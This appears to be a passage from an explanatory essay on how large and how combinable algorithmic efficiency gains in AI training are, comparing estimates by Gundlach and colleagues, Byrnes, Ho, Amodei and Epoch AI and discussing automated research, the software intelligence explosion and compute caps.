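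A given pace of progress requires fewer discoveries if some are large. If changes stack fully, one 2× change is worth nearly four 1.2× changes, and one 2× change plus four 1.2× changes is enough for a 4× gain in a year. A 10× change every four years would contribute an average of about 1.8× a year. If rare large changes supply most of the progress, poor stacking among the small ones has little effect on the pace.

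### A few changes that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues hold a strong version of this view. In their reconstruction of progress up to 2023, two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total log-gain. The move from LSTMs to Transformers contributes 72%, and the switch to Chinchilla scaling contributes 16%. They conclude that progress comes in bursts, with long periods of small refinements between rare changes of architecture.

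Measured algorithmic progress can therefore continue at a steady rate without new discoveries. Suppose a developer trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year and increases only the compute each time. By Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, the model's compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage increases with scale. Its gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2×. Someone measuring from the LSTM would count the 63% annual growth as algorithmic progress.

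Gundlach and colleagues argue that the pace of algorithmic progress depends on compute. They estimate that at 10¹⁶ operations, the algorithmic gain over the decade could be only about 20×, less than the 32× hardware gain Moore's law would give in ten years. They warn that limits on energy, chips or training runs could therefore slow algorithmic progress as well.

The 22,000× figure is 6.5 times the 3,360× total from Gundlach and colleagues. They left out better tokenisers (1.68×) and better data (up to 3×) because the published estimates were too uncertain. Multiplied together, these would give up to about 5× and close most of the gap, but nobody has tested whether they multiply with each other or with the rest of the recipe.

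Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that AI capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent changes yield little more when compute is flat, so Epoch AI thinks better data is the likelier explanation.

### Byrnes's accounting

Byrnes estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, not counting the Transformer itself and well-chosen settings for it, have probably yielded a gain of less than 10×, or roughly 30% a year. This is roughly the product of up to 3× for mixture of experts, under 1.5× for smaller changes such as those in the Retro Transformer experiment, and perhaps 2× for changes that Gundlach and colleagues did not test. He describes himself as far from an expert and says he has never trained a language model.

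Byrnes's total of about 9× depends on how the smaller changes stack. He used their combined gain. Using the 3.55× predicted from ablations instead would raise the total to about 21×, and using the 2.7× that Gundlach and colleagues obtained from individual runs would raise it to about 16×. He also assumes that the three parts of the total multiply with one another, which no one has tested experimentally.

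Byrnes puts improvements in how software uses particular hardware in a separate category because they have a ceiling. A processor can't run faster than its peak speed, and a number can't take up less than one bit. Such work also often just recovers efficiency lost in scaling up. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' peak speed, then buys more chips and falls to 40% because the chips must communicate more. If its engineers restore 60%, that is a 1.5× gain. But multiplying the growth in chips by 1.5× would be double-counting, because the company uses the same share of peak speed as it did before it bought more chips.

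Published figures support him on this point. A commenter on the post listed the share of peak speed that several large training systems reached between 2019 and 2025. The figures ranged from 30% to 55%, with no clear upward trend.

Byrnes suspects that Amodei's 4× a year includes such double counting. He reasons that Amodei must mean a total of at least 3,000× over seven years, which he finds implausible. But Amodei gave 4× as the current rate. If the yearly gain rose steadily on a log scale from 1.68× in 2020 to 4× in 2025, the total over those five years would be about 120×, compared with about 1,000× at a constant 4×. Other commenters made the same objection, and Byrnes replied that he would be surprised if progress were much faster now, since easy improvements should have been more plentiful in 2020.

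### What made nanochat 600 times cheaper

Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, which matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. According to figures from Karpathy that Byrnes cites, OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and nanochat cost $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes divides the saving as follows:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
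| Better learning algorithms | 5× |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5× |
| Better training data | 8× |
| Product | 600× |

Only the hardware factor comes from a measured trend, a 30% yearly improvement in computing power per dollar. Byrnes chose the others as plausible values that multiply to 600×, so the match is not evidence that they are right or that the gains are independent.

The data and algorithm factors are the pair whose product is most doubtful. Multiplied, they give 40×, but in the September 2026 grid of seven recipes and seven text collections, the combined gain was about a third of the product of the separate gains. If the gains overlap as much in nanochat, better algorithms and data would account for about 13× of its saving, and the remaining threefold difference would need another explanation. The grid used much smaller training runs, so the overlap may be different at nanochat's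 size. Retraining nanochat on GPT-2's data, and the GPT-2 recipe on nanochat's data, would mostly settle how large the overlap is.

### Progress from data

The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data, and Epoch AI considers his argument the best one for that view. Developers have moved from uncurated web pages to filtered and synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. They also spend heavily on training data. One supplier, Surge AI, had more than $1 billion in revenue by August 2025.

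Some of the gain from data comes from compute that the estimates leave out. DistilBERT, a small language model, kept 97% of its larger teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. The apparent gain of more than 30× excludes the compute used to train the teacher, whose outputs the small model needed. As Epoch AI notes, distillation lets a developer reach an existing level of capability with less compute, but it does not make the largest models more capable. A developer who multiplied this 30× by the gain from a new architecture would overestimate how much either helps at the frontier.

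Gains from data may also run out at different rates. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that filtering pretraining text gives a one-time boost, because a developer can remove bad pages only once. But developers may be able to keep producing new data for the stages after pretraining, partly with the help of AI systems.

Ho and colleagues, however, measured loss on fixed test texts, and Byrnes argues that better data improves this measure much less than it improves scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Data may therefore explain much of the improvement that users notice but little of the 22,000× gain, so data progress does not settle the dispute over the figure of 3× a year.

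### Epoch AI's reassessment

In his reassessment for Epoch AI, Ho raised his best guess from about 3× a year to about 10×, with an 80% credible interval of 2× to 50×. The new figure covers everything that lowers the training compute needed for a given capability, including data and post-training. The estimates he reviewed had error ranges spanning 1.1× to 300× a year.

Ho also doubts that new algorithms alone could raise efficiency 10× a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient, but their algorithms do not look different enough to explain such a gain. Ho thinks that better data and scale dependence both contribute, but he is not sure that either explanation fits the numbers.

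The main estimates differ partly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Learning algorithms since 2018, beyond the Transformer | About 1.3× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Selected changes since the LSTM, with compute growing as it did until 2023 | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues | All changes that lowered loss on standard texts until 2023 | About 3× |
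| Amodei | Compute multipliers at leading companies in 2025 | About 4× |
| Epoch AI | All training software, including data and later training stages | About 10× |

If changes keep half of their log-gain when combined, these rates would require 3 to 25 changes a year, each worth 1.2× on its own. But in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, most of the 2.1× comes from using more compute with two known changes, so that gain requires hardly any new ones.

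### Unpublished changes

Outsiders can only test changes that companies have disclosed. A commenter on Byrnes's post listed more than a dozen methods that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, all from published reports on DeepSeek's models and Kimi K2. One of the study's researchers replied that several of these methods came after mid-2023, the latest date the study covers. Companies that publish less may have many more methods that they have not disclosed.

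The same commenter cited Gopher, which DeepMind trained in 2021, as evidence of hidden know-how. Gopher needed roughly a tenth of the compute that two open model families from 2023 needed to reach the same HellaSwag scores, and the Gopher paper describes no algorithm that obviously explains the difference. Byrnes replied that the cause could be data, because Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books.

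A company's secret methods also have to stack with the public ones to give it an advantage. If it has ten unpublished changes worth 1.2× each, their combined gain depends on how many fix faults that published changes already fix. Rivals' ability to catch up also limits the size of any lasting advantage. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months, apparently with less training compute, though Epoch AI notes that distillation may have helped.

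### What automated researchers could do about interactions

Whether training improvements stack has become a more pressing question because AI systems may come to do most AI research. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems would find training improvements that lead to better AI systems, and progress would speed up even if the supply of chips stayed fixed. This would require a steady supply of improvements that still work when combined.

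Agents can test single changes quickly on small models. Suppose an agent has 20 candidate changes and each test takes five minutes, as in the nanochat search. Testing the baseline and each change alone takes 21 runs, or less than two hours. Adding all 190 pairs brings the total to 211 runs, or about 18 hours. Testing every possible combination takes about a million runs, or ten years on one machine. Repeating runs to measure noise increases all of these figures.

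An agent could therefore test all the pairs, which human researchers rarely do, on a small model in less than a day. The tests might reveal useful dependences, such as the one between a larger replay memory and multi-step targets in game-playing agents. For larger models, however, the cost of each run matters more than the researcher's time. If a convincing test cost $100,000, testing the single changes would cost $2.1 million, and adding the pairs would bring the total to $21 million.

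Small tests cannot fully replace large ones. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Experiments already use most of the research and development compute at some companies. At OpenAI in 2024, they used about 90% of it and final training runs used 10%, according to an estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

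Agents may also be much better at some parts of the work than others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts that they will help most where results are easy to check, such as making a program run faster, and less with new architectures. By Amdahl's law, if agents can improve only one of two parts that cost the same, the total cost can never fall by more than half, so progress would speed up for a while and then stall.

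An experiment by METR on the NanoGPT speedrun fits this pattern. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that human contributors' labour costs roughly $2,500 for each 1% speed-up. An agent found its first speed-ups more cheaply, but its gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars. The paper attributes this to agents quickly using up the improvements that are easy to find. The agent's later ideas may also have overlapped with its earlier ones, which would have the same effect. The agent's results come from a single run, so the level at which its gains flatten is uncertain.

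### When would progress sustain itself?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* works out when AI progress would accelerate without more people or chips. The condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

- the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort
- the proportional rise in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks
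- the number of points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7

The paper sets the first number at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, and the third at 6.5. The condition then holds if one extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, after the score of Anthropic's models had risen by 16 points. That is about 9% a point, and the paper considers the fourfold figure very likely too high. It concludes that AI progress was not yet sustaining itself but that the effect is probably growing.

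Stacking affects the first number. The 3× a year already reflects past overlaps, but future changes might stack less well, for example because the easiest independent ones have already been found. If they kept half as much of their log-gain when combined as past ones did, the same growth in research would produce half as much growth in efficiency, and the threshold would double to about 31% a point.

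The threshold is just as sensitive to the estimate of past progress. If we use Epoch AI's estimate of 10× a year instead of 3×, the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the 9% from the engineers' reports and would reverse the paper's conclusion. But the 10× includes gains from data, and the calculation assumes that research effort still only triples each year. That may no longer be true, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

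### Progress with a fixed amount of compute

If most gains need larger training runs, automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips may run out of useful improvements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithm quality and T is training compute. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A further adds nothing unless T also rises.

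Forethought, a research organisation, puts the gain in algorithmic efficiency at 155× when compute is fixed at 10¹⁸ operations. At that rate, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Even this gain depends almost entirely on the move from LSTMs to Transformers.

Forethought argues that scale dependence could also make a software intelligence explosion more likely. If larger runs make new kinds of improvement possible, the rate of discovery at small scale poorly predicts the rate on future chips. Large gains are also easier to notice. At today's scale, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin, but a small early test might have missed the difference. An automated search that began with much more compute might therefore find many improvements that nobody can detect now.

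Epoch AI is slightly sceptical. Ho considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than he did before studying scale dependence, but does not think the need for compute rules it out. Agents might find changes that scale well despite looking poor in small tests, or many changes that help at every scale. He also notes that compute may limit improvements in data less.

Proposals to limit AI development depend on the same numbers. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10²⁴ operations and assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3× a year. After five years at that rate, a run at the cap would match one about 240 times larger that used today's methods. If efficiency at fixed compute doubles only every 13 months, the factor is about 25, so the cap would hold back capabilities for much longer. Forethought expects that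 letting compute grow while trying to slow algorithmic research would work less well than supporters hope, because larger training runs make scale-dependent improvements easier to find.
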